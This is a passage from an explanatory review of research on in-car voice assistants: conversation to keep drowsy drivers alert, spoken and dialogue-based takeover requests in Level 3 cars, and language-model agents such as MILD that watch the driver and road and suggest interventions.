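With the assistant, drivers put their hands back on the wheel sooner and their feet back on the pedals later, and the time they took to look up hardly changed. Mahajan, Large and colleagues found no significant difference in average takeover time between the two drives in *Exploring the effectiveness of a digital Voice Assistant to maintain driver alertness*, a companion paper on the same 24 people. They suggest that drivers who knew what was coming moved their feet to the pedals without hurrying, whereas sleepy ones may have stamped on the brake by instinct. That is plausible, and it would make the slower return to the pedals a good sign.

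Yet the main paper's abstract reports that the assistant "increased the likelihood of making a timely takeover by 39%". The figure comes from a duration model, a method that researchers also use to study how long patients survive after treatment. Here the event is taking over, and a driver "survives" for as long as she has not done so. The model assumes that the logarithm of her takeover time T is a weighted sum of things about her and the drive:

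ln T = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

One of the x's is 1 if the driver had the assistant and 0 if she did not, and its estimated weight is −0.5. Because the sum is the logarithm of the takeover time, adding −0.5 multiplies that time by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. So the model predicts that a driver takes 39% less time to take over with the assistant, other things being equal. This does not mean she is 39% more likely to take over in time, a mistake Cockram and colleagues repeat when they describe drivers as 39% more likely to complete a successful takeover.

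How much a shorter takeover time improves a driver's chances of taking over in time depends on the deadline. The model also estimates how much takeover times vary, so the effect can be calculated. Suppose half the drivers without an assistant have taken over after four seconds. After three seconds, about 19% of them would have done so, compared with 80% of drivers with the assistant. After six seconds, 97% of drivers without the assistant and nearly all drivers with it would have taken over. Under Regulation 157, which gives drivers at least ten seconds in most cases, the difference would hardly matter.

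There are also reasons to doubt the 39%. The model holds constant how much each driver looked at the mirrors, the road, the speedometer and the signs. But the assistant was supposed to change where people looked, so the model removes part of the assistant's effect. That may be why the model shows a large gain when the plain averages show none. It also estimates the effects of ten variables from only 24 people, which makes the results unstable. The conference version, which used a slightly different set of variables, put the gain at 31%. It also estimated that women took 72% longer than men, compared with 21% in the published paper. Even if the published model is right, its standard error allows for a gain anywhere from about 10% to 59%.

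Any gain might also have come from the information the assistant gave. It was silent for the last minute before the takeover request, but it had already told drivers about a pedestrian crossing and a new speed limit ahead. Drivers who heard this had less to work out when the beeps came. A dashboard message could have given the same information to a driver who was awake to read it.

### A language model on a test track

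Large language models removed the need for actors and recordings. In *Chatbot and Fatigued Driver* (2024), Huang, Zhao and colleagues tested one in a driving simulator and recorded the drivers' brain activity with scalp electrodes. Cockram and colleagues report that both frequent and infrequent conversations produced more measured arousal than no conversation, and that simple dialogue worked best. Talking would be expected to stimulate the brain more than silence, but measurements taken during a conversation can't show whether the driver stays more alert after it ends.

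Cockram and colleagues, who work mainly at Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane, tested the idea outside the simulator. The driver-monitoring supplier Seeing Machines part-funded the study, and two of the authors came from the company. Their assistant, Zoe, used OpenAI's GPT-4 and spoke through open-ear headphones, so the driver could still hear the car. It asked drivers what they could see around them or whether they had noticed any wildlife. The researchers instructed it to remind drivers that the road came first and to stop if it became a distraction.

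Forty people rode in a prototype Level 3 electric car on a closed track, at up to 50 km/h, with a safety driver beside them. They first watched short documentaries for half an hour and received three takeover requests. Then the safety driver turned the videos off, and the car drove seven identical three-minute laps while the participants had nothing to do. Twenty-five of them had one two-minute conversation with Zoe, and the other 15 had none.

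| Minutes into the laps | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | All drivers rate their sleepiness |
| 15 | Zoe starts talking to 25 of the 40 |
| 17 | Zoe stops |
| 18 | All drivers rate their sleepiness again |
| 18 to 21 | Takeover request |

The drivers had also rated themselves before setting off. Cockram and colleagues found an interaction between group and time (F(2,76) = 5.51, p = 0.006), meaning that the two groups' ratings changed differently over time. The groups had similar ratings before the drive and at minute 12. After that, the ratings of people who talked to Zoe fell, while those of the others ended up clearly higher than before the drive. The difference between the groups was significant only in the last rating.

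This result is more convincing than one from a simulator because the study used a real car that drove itself. But the last rating came about one minute after Zoe stopped talking. The drivers also gave their ratings aloud to the safety driver, after an introductory video had told them that the study was about a conversational agent, so they may have felt some pressure to report that Zoe kept them alert. Since the comparison group sat in silence, the result doesn't show that conversation works better than a radio or a chime.

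These drivers were not very sleepy either. At minute 12 the average rating across both groups was 4.3, on a scale where 3 means alert and 5 means neither alert nor sleepy. European cars must warn the driver at a rating of 8. Many of the drivers were in late middle age or older. The experiment therefore tested whether a chat makes bored people like these more alert during the day.

Cockram and colleagues do not report how well drivers handled the takeover request on the last lap, as they considered takeover performance outside the paper's scope. They used the request mainly to remind drivers, before the interviews, that a Level 3 car may ask them to take over.

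### How drivers reacted to Zoe

Nearly everyone interviewed agreed that Zoe woke people up. One driver declined its first question by saying, "Not really... but thanks for asking, you keep me awake." Videos from the car showed drivers smiling, joking and looking around more while Zoe talked, though some kept yawning and blinking slowly after Zoe had talked to them.

Another driver instinctively touched the steering wheel when the voice began, then relaxed on realising it was not a takeover request. This was harmless on a closed track, but on a motorway a startled driver who pulls the wheel might switch off the automation and be driving before she has looked at the road. A car that chats with its driver would need a takeover request that nobody could mistake for conversation.

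Drivers could find the conversation useful without enjoying it. One said, "It was boring. It was... alerting, but, yeah, really boring." Some disliked talking to a machine at all. One was frustrated that Zoe would not discuss American politics, while another wanted an alertness check and no politics. Cockram and colleagues group users into three types, according to whether they want safety, entertainment or company, but note that people shifted between types during a single drive.

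The complaint that matters most for safety is distraction. It came up most often among drivers whose sleepiness had not risen before Zoe spoke, some of whom were alert because they did not trust the car. Others pointed out that a question about the scenery might take a driver's eyes off the road. In a Level 3 car that is allowed, but many of the drivers were still thinking in terms of ordinary driving, where it would be a fair objection. The pattern suggests that an assistant should first check whether the driver is drowsy, and Cockram and colleagues recommend using a driver monitoring system to time the conversation. (The distraction that conversation itself causes comes up again with the language-model agents that intervene while people drive.)

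### How long the effect lasts

Each of these experiments lasted about an hour at most, and none followed drivers long enough to find out when the effect wears off. Mahajan and colleagues expect it to be temporary. One of their drivers reported that the assistant kept her alert only while it was talking and then left her drowsier, because she had come to depend on it. This is only one driver's comment, but drivers who rely on a voice to keep them awake may make less effort themselves.

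Novelty may also have improved the results. One of Vid's drivers said they were "almost excited to 'play' with its capabilities", and that excitement is unlikely to last through a year of commuting. If the effect fades within minutes, the car has to keep talking. At the Nottingham rate of one exchange every three minutes, a two-hour drive would involve about 40 exchanges. One of Zoe's passengers suggested two or three minutes of talk every 20 minutes instead, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

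Timing the conversation to come just before a takeover request could help. A Level 3 car can often predict from its map that it will need the driver at a motorway exit in ten minutes. It could leave her alone until a few minutes before the request, when being alert is most useful, and then start a conversation. This would work even if the effect were short, as long as it outlasted the conversation. It would not help with takeovers the car cannot predict, such as when a load falls off a lorry.

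Little is known about whether conversation makes the takeover itself safer. In experiments summarised by North Carolina State University, spoken prompts helped people take the wheel of a partially automated car, whether or not the prompts were about driving. The researchers thought the unrelated prompts helped by relieving boredom. When drivers also had a demanding mental task, even the driving-related prompts did not help. This fits the theory of shrinking attention fairly well, since extra demand helps a driver who has too little to do but not one who already has too much.

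To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary the gap between the end of the conversation and the takeover request, from a few seconds to perhaps twenty minutes, and measure how well people drive afterwards. They would also need a comparison group that listens to music or a podcast. Zoe's track already had a takeover request at the end of the last lap, so a future paper may partly answer the question.

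### Drivers who need sleep

The standard advice to a sleepy driver is to stop, have some caffeine and take a short nap. Large and colleagues describe conversation as a way to raise alertness temporarily without treating the cause, not as a substitute for these measures.

The best evidence on drivers who are actually drowsy comes from Zhang, Carsten and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Adopting Voice Assistants Countermeasures on Alerting Drowsy Drivers Across Age*. They had 29 men each complete five manual drives in a simulator under imitated late-night conditions, according to ETSC's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025). A voice assistant used poems to keep them awake. In different sessions, the men listened to something meaningless to them, listened to something meaningful, repeated what they heard, answered questions, or had no assistant.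 The researchers recruited only people who knew no French, presumably so that French verse could serve as the meaningless version.

Answering questions and repeating phrases worked best. The men's average sleepiness rating was 8.0 with no assistant, 6.3 when they repeated phrases and 5.3 when they answered questions. Skin conductance, which rises with arousal, was nearly twice as high when they answered questions as when they had no assistant. The improvement from answering was twice what Mahajan and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison.

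The newer experiment also supports making the driver answer rather than just listen. Mahajan and colleagues found that people who said little to the assistant were as alert as those who said a lot, and concluded that attentive listening may be enough. But they compared nine quiet people with ten talkative ones, who had chosen for themselves how much to speak. The newer experiment is a fairer test because each man went through every condition.

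Conversation can make even a very drowsy person feel more awake, at least while it lasts. The danger is that a driver will trust that feeling. In *Stimulating Conversation*, Large and colleagues warn that people often overestimate their alertness, and that a stimulating environment can hide how much sleep they have missed. The tiredness remains when the stimulation ends. A driver who would have pulled over at eleven o'clock might keep talking and drive until midnight. Tesla's offer to let a drowsy driver "stay focused" by turning on Full Self-Driving raises the same concern.

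The conversation could also distort the car's assessment of the driver. Suppose the car detects slow blinks and starts talking to her. Her eyes open wider, she answers sensibly, and the monitoring system rates her as fit to drive. The car hands over at the roadworks and stops talking so as not to distract her. Ten minutes later she is steering by hand, still short of sleep and without the conversation that made her look alert. To guard against this, the car would have to record how drowsy she was before it spoke and give that more weight than how she looks while it is talking.

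For the woman in the opening scene, whose eyes were already closing for a second or two at a time, a chat would have been most useful half an hour earlier. By now it would be better for the assistant to suggest a rest, as the Nottingham assistant did in one of its recordings. It told drivers that they had been on the road for a long time, asked whether they wanted to stop and rest, mentioned a service station ten minutes ahead and offered to book them a room. The papers do not report how many would have accepted.

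## Takeover requests made by voice and dialogue

When the car needs the driver to take over, it can use a chime, a spoken command, or a short dialogue that tells her what is ahead and waits for her replies. A chime is quick but gives no information about the road, while a command can name the hazard. A dialogue can also check what she has understood, but it typically takes 13 or 14 seconds, and a Level 3 car may have only ten seconds to hand over control.

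### Sounds, text and vibration

In *Language-based multimodal displays for the handover of control in autonomous cars*, Politis, Brewster and Pollick (2015) interrupted drivers playing a tablet game with worded warnings, given as speech, as text on the simulator's screen, as vibrations, and in every combination of these. Drivers could tell which warnings were urgent and responded faster to them, and on the whole they did not find the warnings annoying. But drivers absorbed in the tablet often missed the text on the simulator's screen, so they had control of the car without knowing it. About 9% of responses were wrong or missing.

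The same team then compared warnings with and without words in *Using Multimodal Displays to Signify Critical Handovers of Control to Distracted Autonomous Car Drivers* (Politis, Brewster and Pollick, 2017). Twenty people played a card-matching game while a simulated Level 3 car followed another at about 60 mph. About every half minute, the automation failed just as the car ahead braked, and the driver had to brake at once. Some warnings were abstract, with eight quick pulses of tone, red light or vibration over 1.5 seconds. Others used the words "Danger! Collision imminent. You have control!", which an actor spoke in 2.7 seconds, as if somebody she loved were in danger.

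| Warning | Average time to brake | Warnings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 1.03 s | 0.7% |
| Vibration only | 1.36 s | 1.3% |
| Visual only | 2.24 s | 7.2% |
| Sound and visual | 1.00 s | None |
| Sound, vibration and visual | 1.01 s | None |
| All abstract warnings | 1.11 s | 0.6% |
| All warnings in words | 1.42 s | 2.1% |

Drivers appeared to respond about 0.3 seconds more slowly to words than to pulses, but the researchers counted each missed warning as a ten-second response. The percentages imply that 11 of the 14 missed warnings were in words. Without the misses, the average response times were roughly 1.06 seconds for pulses and 1.24 for words. Most of the disadvantage of words came from text on the simulator's screen, and words and pulses worked about equally well when the warning came from the tablet. A spoken command therefore seems to delay a distracted driver's response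 by a fraction of a second at most.

On average, though, drivers braked about halfway through the sentence, before the actor said that they had control. They were probably reacting to the urgent voice and the first word or two. They also knew that a warning was due every half minute and that the right response was always to brake, so these reaction times are close to a best case.

Sound accounted for most of the effect in this experiment, and adding other signals made little difference to how quickly drivers responded. NHTSA published similar advice after a study of Level 3 takeover requests, in which the most effective signals included something the driver could hear or feel. There is less evidence for tailoring the signal to each driver. de Salis, Capallera and colleagues (2020), in *Designing an AI-Companion to Support the Driver in Highly Autonomous Cars*, proposed software that would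 estimate the driver's state from heart activity, skin conductance and breathing, then choose between sound, vibration and visual signals. *Machine learning agent to recommend the best modality for takeover* describes a trial of such a system with 15 drivers in a simulator. The choice of signal changed the predicted quality of the takeover by only about 5%, and the model was trained on just 80 takeovers. A loud sound with a visual signal is a good default, and vibration helps drivers who are wearing headphones or are hard of hearing.

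### Handing over by conversation

A dialogue is meant to rebuild the driver's situation awareness before she takes the wheel. Politis, Langdon and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control*, compared four concepts in a simulator with drivers of widely varying ages. The car counted down, asked the driver about the driving situation, or had her repeat information, with or without added visual and touch cues. Drivers accepted the countdown most readily, then the questions, and liked repetition least, even with the added cues.

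Clark, Stanton and Revell's *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover* describes an experiment at the University of Southampton in which pairs of strangers sat in a simulator with two steering wheels. One played the automated car and drove while the other read. When an experimenter tapped the person driving on the shoulder, that person had to hand over control using only speech. The 40 volunteers tried four scripts, based on shift changes in fields such as medicine and air traffic control and on a countdown Volvo showed in 2015.

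| Script | What happens | Commonest comments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | The person driving lists hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action, and the other repeats them | Safe (9), frustrating (9), inefficient (8) |
| Guided questions | The person driving quizzes the other on the same list | Safe (8), inefficient (8), frustrating (5) |
| Open questions | The person taking over asks whatever they like | Tailored to me (10), safe (6) |
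| Countdown | Sixty seconds, with no information | Unsafe (8), stressful (7), efficient (6) |

Volunteers rated the open questions and the countdown as less work and easier to use than either checklist. But the countdown gives the driver no information about the road, and one volunteer who found it easy added, "I felt pressure to take over quickly". The countdown may have been popular in the 2018 study only because it requires so little of the driver, which is a poor reason to choose it for someone who has been reading for an hour.

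People also needed some help to have a useful conversation. When the pairs could hand over however they liked, they exchanged only a notice and a confirmation in 85% of cases before trying the scripts and in 30% afterwards. Nobody chose read-back in either free session. A new owner whose car asks "Any questions?" may not know what to ask.

### Four kinds of assistant, four kinds of driver

In *Identifying interaction types and functionality for automated vehicle virtual assistants* (2023), Clark, Large and colleagues from Southampton and Nottingham later analysed the 120 conversations from the last free session. They labelled each remark by its function, such as stating a fact, giving advice, asking a question or acknowledging something, then used a clustering program to group the conversations by their mix of these functions.

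| Role | Style | Share | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Information Desk | 39% | Describes the traffic and what is coming, and answers questions |
| Assistant | Supervisor | 33% | Advises when and how to take over |
| Assistant | Interrogator | 18% | Quizzes the driver about the surroundings |
| Assistant | Converser | 11% | Mixes all types of remark, with less focus on the task |
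| Driver | Coordinator | 35% | Acknowledges information and announces readiness |
| Driver | Perceiver | 27% | Reports what they can see |
| Driver | Inquirer | 24% | Asks about the road and the car's intentions |
| Driver | Silent Receiver | 14% | Says little beyond "ready" |

The median handover took 13.5 seconds and four turns, where a turn lasts until the other person starts speaking. A quarter finished within 9 seconds, a quarter took more than 22, and the longest took 72. As expected, takeover time correlated with the number of turns, at 0.84. Each turn took a median of about four seconds, which is a more useful figure for a designer. The Information Desk was the slowest style, with a median of six turns and 19 seconds, about twice as long as the others.

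Clark, Large and colleagues also report that certain styles tended to go together, such as Inquirers with Information Desks, but their counts give little support for this. A chi-squared test of whether the two classifications are related gives about 8 on 9 degrees of freedom, which is consistent with random pairing. So there is little reason to build an assistant that guesses the driver's style and adopts a matching one.

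These conversations took place with no hazard ahead and no deadline, so people under pressure would probably have said less. The researchers did not compare how well people drove after each style, so the Information Desk's extra time may or may not have improved their understanding of the road. The assistant was also a person, whereas a car has to recognise the driver's speech and work out a reply, and any delay adds to the four seconds.

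### The agent drivers liked

A car can also sound friendlier without holding a dialogue. *Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance* reports a Virginia Tech experiment in which 24 young drivers each made four simulated Level 3 trips. The agent was either a voice alone or a small humanoid robot that spoke. Its remarks about the road were either terse ("Red light ahead") or conversational ("We are waiting for the signal to turn green"). The takeover requests were the same in all conditions, for instance "Take over immediately. Fog ahead." Drivers had 4.5 seconds to take over, because seven seconds had proved too easy in a pilot test.

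Average takeover times were between 1.40 and 1.46 seconds with all four agents. The requests took about 2.6 seconds to say, so the typical driver had switched off the automation before the voice finished naming the hazard. Giving the command before the reason makes sense when time is short, but the driver is already driving by the time they hear the reason.

The conversational voice was the favourite of 11 of the 24 drivers, while only one chose the terse robot. Yet drivers rated the robots as more accurate and more trustworthy than the voices, although both gave exactly the same information. They also found the robots distracting, and some disliked being stared at.

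Driving after the takeover was somewhat better with the conversational style. Drivers held their lane more steadily at the roadworks, and they drove through more slowly with the conversational voice than with the terse one. In fog, in tunnels and when a pedestrian stepped out, they made gentler sideways movements. The researchers suggest that the terse agent irritated people, and that irritated people drive faster. The effect is plausible but not very secure, because they tested about 30 possible effects on driving and found five significant ones, where chance alone would produce one or two.

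Situation awareness, however, was lower with the conversational agents than with the terse ones when the researchers froze the simulator to test it. It was also lower with voices than with robots. Drivers drove well after using their favourite agent but were less aware of their surroundings while it was talking. The researchers suspect that drivers relied on the agent to tell them things. The wording may matter too, since "Red light ahead" gives a driver something to look for, whereas "We are waiting" describes what the car is already doing. An agent that said "We'll be stopping at the red light ahead" might be both pleasant and informative.

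### Explanations and mistakes

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested the effect of an agent's errors on 30 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car with a robot agent. The robot was always accurate for half of the drivers, while one in three pieces of information it gave the other half was wrong. Each driver made one trip with an agent that explained every event in full, then one with an agent that gave the basic facts and waited for the driver to say "more information".

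Drivers with the accurate agent took over an average of 1.54 seconds after it finished asking, and those with the unreliable agent took 2.45 seconds. These times are not comparable with the Virginia Tech times above, which are measured from the start of the request. How much the agent explained made no difference to how quickly drivers took over. Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for more information, and only three asked about more than four of the events.

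The researchers told drivers that they could refuse a request, but drivers did so only nine times in 240. When the agent explained only when asked, drivers with an unreliable agent refused more often than those with an accurate one. When the agent explained everything, the two groups complied about equally. Full explanations may make a faulty agent more persuasive, which would be worrying. But the full explanations always came on the first trip, so drivers may instead have become more sceptical as they heard more mistakes.

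Taylor and colleagues treat the shorter takeover time as better performance, which is right if the request is sound. But if a third of what the agent says is false, it is sensible for the driver to spend an extra 0.9 seconds looking at the road. At 130 km/h the car covers about 33 metres in that time. A driver with ten seconds to take over can spare the extra 0.9 seconds, but four seconds may be too short.

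### Tone, wording and gender

In *Watch Out!* (2019), Wong, Brumby and colleagues studied assertive voices as a way to reach distracted drivers in semi-autonomous cars. They concluded in follow-up work that such voices get attention faster, which fits the Glasgow finding that people respond sooner to more urgent warnings.

Drivers also seem to accept firm wording. In *Effects of Wording and Gendered Voices on Acceptability of Voice Assistants* (Jestin, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), people rated a formal, commanding prompt above an informal one on most of the desirable qualities measured. *Polite speech strategies and their impact on drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles* reports two experiments with apparently conflicting results. People found polite cars more sociable and trustworthy, and giving a reason for each request and thanking the driver for cooperating seemed to work best.

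The two results are easier to reconcile if the car has time for both commands and courtesy. A command suits the last ten seconds before a takeover, when any courtesy delays the instruction. Reasons and thanks suit an early notice or the moment after the handover. The Virginia Tech drivers liked friendly remarks between takeovers, but every takeover request was the same blunt order, and they responded to it promptly.

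Jestin and colleagues also compared synthetic voices. People found a voice called "Matthew" less artificial and more desirable than "Joanna" or the gender-ambiguous "Jordan", but the researchers warn against concluding that people prefer male voices. The three voices differ in much more than gender, and "Matthew" may just have been better made. *Artificial intelligence voice gender, gender role congruity, and trust in automated vehicles* (Zhang, Yang and Robert, 2025) studied the match between voice and driver. The University of Michigan, where the research took place, reports that people trusted an automated car more when its voice matched their own gender, and that a similar age mainly strengthened the emotional bond.

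A carmaker could easily let owners choose the voice, but more trust may not make a handover safer. Drivers need to trust a request enough to act on it and still check the road themselves. The Virginia Tech results suggest that comfortable drivers may check it less.

### When obeying is the wrong response

A fast response is safer only if the driver should be taking over. A Level 3 car that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle may hand control on a motorway to a driver who has just looked up from a film, when it could have carried on. A request that is needed can also do harm if it contains an error. If the voice wrongly says that the left lane is clear, a driver who believes it may move left without looking.

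Unfit drivers present a harder problem, because a request that succeeds in getting their attention may put them in more danger. A Level 3 car stops by itself if nobody responds, so a drunk driver who sleeps through a mild chime may be safer than one who is woken by a commanding voice and grabs the wheel.

How much this matters depends on who the extra responders are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car stopping by itself has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash, a fit driver who takes over has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and a drunk one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Persuading fit drivers to respond would then prevent 9 serious crashes per 100,000 handovers, while persuading drunk drivers would cause 90 more. An assertive voice would do more harm than good if more than one in 11 of the people it persuades were unfit. One in 11 would be much too high an estimate for all drivers, but sleepy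 and drunk drivers are likely to be heavily overrepresented among people who ignore an ordinary request and respond only to a commanding one.

This is an argument against making the voice ever more insistent, at least in cars that can stop safely. It does not apply to Level 2, where waking a driver is nearly always better than leaving her asleep. At Level 3, a designer could reserve the most insistent voice for drivers the monitoring system judges distracted, and have the car prepare to stop early when the system judges the driver drowsy. If the car has good evidence that the driver is drunk, it should avoid asking her to take over, although Regulation 157 does not provide for a planned stop without a transition demand.

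In these cases, a dialogue has one advantage over a command. If the driver gives no answer or a confused one, that can reveal a problem that a hand on the wheel would have hidden. But this test detects sleepiness and confusion better than moderate drinking.

### What fits into ten seconds

The script below is for an unplanned event, such as a lane closure the car has only just detected. It allows about half a second per word, the rate of the spoken requests in the Glasgow and Virginia Tech experiments. The signals follow the sequence in Regulation 157.

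| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A tone sounds, the seat vibrates, a picture of hands on a wheel appears and the car stops the film |
| 0.5 to 2 | The voice says "Take over now" |
| 2 to 3.5 | The voice says "Left lane closed" |
| 2 to 4 | A typical driver looks up, takes the wheel and makes her first input |
| 4 | If she has not responded, the vibration gets stronger and the voice repeats the command |
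| 4 to 10 | The voice stays silent if she has taken over, so that she can concentrate on the lane |
| 10 | If nobody has taken over, the car starts its minimal risk manoeuvre and says "Stopping now" |

Ten seconds is too short to include a question. At four seconds a turn, one question and one answer would take eight seconds. The driver also needs a takeover buffer of about six seconds after her first input, so the talking has to end by about the fourth second. Only a quarter of the handovers that Clark, Large and colleagues analysed finished within nine seconds, and those drivers did not have to deal with roadworks.

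The voice names the hazard because doing so takes little time and may help the driver decide where to look. If the car cannot identify the hazard, it should not name one. Results from Taylor and colleagues suggest that a wrong detail could make the driver slower to trust the next request.

### What fits into sixty seconds

With a minute's notice, the car can explain the situation and check what the driver has seen. This script is for a car travelling at 130 km/h that would reach known roadworks in 60 seconds if it kept its speed. If nobody answers the formal demand, the car needs the 524 metres calculated earlier. It covers that distance in 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h, so it must make the demand by second 45.

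| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | The voice says "Roadworks in one minute. You will need to drive. Please look up" |
| 6 to 16 | Silence, while the driver puts down her tablet, sits up and looks around |
| 16 to 20 | The voice asks "What is in the lane on your left?" |
| 20 to 25 | She checks and answers, perhaps "a white van" |
| 25 to 31 | The voice says "That lane closes ahead. Stay in this one. The limit is 80" |
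| 31 to 40 | The voice invites a question, she asks one and the car answers it |
| 40 to 45 | Silence, while she watches the road |
| 45 to 55 | The formal takeover request, as in the ten-second script |
| 55 to 64 | If nobody has taken over, the car brakes to a stop, about 18 metres before the roadworks |

The question is about the next lane because the cones are still well over a kilometre away, and the driver can't yet see which lane is open. Asking her which lane is open would only test whether she had heard the car. The car must also be able to check her answer, so the voice assistant needs data from the driving automation.

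If she doesn't answer, the car can drop the invitation to ask questions and repeat its own question. If she is still silent at second 35, it can issue the formal demand ten seconds early, which gives it about 360 metres more road to find a hard shoulder. If she answers wrongly, it can tell her about the van and ask her to look again.

The pauses are long because a driver can't study the mirrors while she is working out what to say. The volunteers who disliked the checklists mostly complained about the effort of verifying each item. Asking the driver one question that requires a look to the side, then letting her ask one of her own, keeps what people found useful and drops most of the repetition.

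A sixty-second warning is still too short for a driver who replies that she is too tired to drive, because the car covers only about 2.2 kilometres in that time and may already have passed the last exit before the roadworks.

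## Language-model agents that watch the driver and intervene

Software that monitors the driver and the road ahead throughout a trip could mention tiredness before the driver passes the last exit. Language models make such software easier to build because they can combine many observations and put the result into words. Research teams have built several such systems, but the systems carmakers sell are much more limited.

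### What the assistants on sale do

In mid-2026, Google began putting its language model, Gemini, into cars that run its Android Automotive software (Ubergizmo, *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive*, 2026). In October it added Personal Intelligence, which tailors Gemini's help to each user (Diaz, *Gemini's Personal Intelligence buckles up for Android Auto drivers*, 2026). General Motors, which already offers Gemini, confirmed in August that it would launch its own in-car assistant later that year to work alongside Google's (Walford, *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant*, 2026). *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) lists similar products or projects at Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla, Renault and Volkswagen, for uses such as infotainment, diagnostics and personal suggestions.

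No carmaker appears to have announced a language-model assistant that reads the driver monitor or issues takeover requests. Carmakers publish little about what data their assistants receive, so at least one may already receive drowsiness alerts. An assistant is less likely to be issuing takeover requests, because few cars on sale issue them now that Mercedes has shelved Drive Pilot, and Regulation 157 prescribes most of the signals. GM is worth watching because it announced eyes-off driving and conversational AI together in October 2025.

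The commercial purpose of these products may also conflict with judging drivers. Carscoops' *Your Car's New AI Assistant Is Very Friendly* (2026) attributes the friendliness mostly to a wish for the owner's money. A company that sells services through a friendly assistant has some reason not to have it tell customers they shouldn't be driving.

### MILD: linking the cabin to the road

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MILD*, describe the most complete research design. It is for Level 2 cars, and it gives advice without steering or braking. The name stands for "Mediator-in-the-Loop-Driving", because the software sits between the driver and the automation. It works in four steps:

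1. A perception model takes in a ten-second clip from cameras facing the driver and the road, and repeats this every two seconds. It outputs labels, such as where the driver is looking and how dense the traffic is, and a short text on how the situation began, changed and ended.
2. A search program finds the traffic rules, vehicle limits and driver preferences that apply.
3. A small language model, the "strategy agent", writes a plan in a fixed format. It can suggest something to the driver, show or speak a message, or adjust the heating, sound and lighting. It must give a reason for each action and point to the evidence.
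4. A rule-based checker, the "validator", examines the plan. Any explicit steering, throttle or brake command makes the plan invalid.

The validator also helps to train the strategy agent. GPT-5 drafted example plans, and people revised 68.5% of them. The strategy agent learned to imitate the revised plans. It then wrote two plans for each situation, the validator scored both, and the training pushed the model towards the better one. The score is

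score = 0.5 × compliance + 0.3 × evidence + 0.2 × structure

where each part runs from 0 to 1. Compliance starts at 1 and falls with the seriousness and number of violations, and it reaches 0 for any plan that breaks a traffic law. But such a plan can still score 0.5 overall if its evidence and format are perfect. That does little harm when the score only ranks two candidates during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the validator could also screen plans in the car, and there a breach of the law should block the plan outright, whatever its total.

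The training worked well at its goal of reducing plans that tell the car how to steer, accelerate or brake. The table gives the share of correctly formatted plans that contained such instructions. AIDE is a collection of real driving clips filmed inside and outside the car. "Mixed" randomly pairs drivers from one collection with road scenes from another, so it is a weaker test.

| Strategy model | AIDE | Mixed |
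|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without special training | 2.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2, without special training | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.2, after imitating the examples | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.2, after training with the validator | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3, after imitating the examples | 8.0% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3, after training with the validator | 0.35% | 1.0% |

A system that writes a plan every two seconds writes 1,800 an hour, so even a 0.35% rate would mean about six forbidden suggestions per hour of driving. The car would still need the validator to catch them.

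The perception model is a bigger weakness. On cabin videos, its best version got the driver's full set of distraction labels right only 48% of the time, compared with 90% for whether the hands were on the wheel. A validator that compares a plan with these labels can't detect errors in the labels.

Wang and colleagues also asked 20 drivers to rate plans from 1 to 5 without telling them which version had produced each one. When the problem lay with the driver, plans averaged 4.5 for adequacy with the full system and 2.9 without the cabin view. When the problem lay on the road, they averaged 4.6 with the full system and 2.2 without the road view. The system needs both views. But the raters were judging plans for recorded scenes, so the ratings don't show that people would drive better with MILD. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it on the road or in a simulator with a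 driver responding.

Adapting to a driver's preferences could cause trouble. In one example, an anxious driver who is sensitive to noise is parking in heavy traffic, and MILD's plan cools the cabin to 23°C and reduces audible and repeated alerts. That is considerate when parking, but a drowsiness alarm has to be unpleasant to work, so the system would need a rule that a dislike of noise never makes that alarm quieter.

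MILD is also too slow for emergencies. It returns a plan within 1.54 seconds in 95% of cases, but a hazard that appears just after one clip ends can go unprocessed for two seconds until the next. The advice may therefore come 3.5 seconds after the hazard appears, and a car at 130 km/h covers nearly 130 metres in that time. For this reason, Wang and colleagues leave emergencies to the driving automation.

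### A risk score that a language model puts into words

In MILD, the language model chooses the action. In *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (Inoshita, 2026), a formula calculates how urgent the situation is, and the model only writes the warning.

Recognition software first labels four things in a short video clip, which are the driver's emotion, the driver's behaviour, the traffic and the car's movement. It attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each label. Inoshita gives every label a fixed risk, also between 0 and 1, and every category a weight. The total risk is

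R = sum of (weight × label risk × confidence)

A total below 0.3 is low risk and calls for a gentle tone. From 0.3 up to 0.6 is medium risk and calls for a warning, and 0.6 or more is high risk and calls for an urgent message. Here is the calculation for a weary driver who is nodding off in a traffic jam, assuming full confidence in every input.

| Category | Label | Weight | Label risk | Confidence | Contribution |
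|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Weariness | 0.35 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Behaviour | Dozing off | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Traffic | Traffic jam | 0.20 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Car's movement | Moving forward | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | | | 0.69 (high) |

Suppose that dark glasses or poor light reduce the confidence in "dozing off" to 0.4. Its contribution falls from 0.25 to 0.10, the total falls to 0.54, and the message drops from urgent to a warning. The message changes because the detection is less certain, although the driver is just as likely to hit the car in front.

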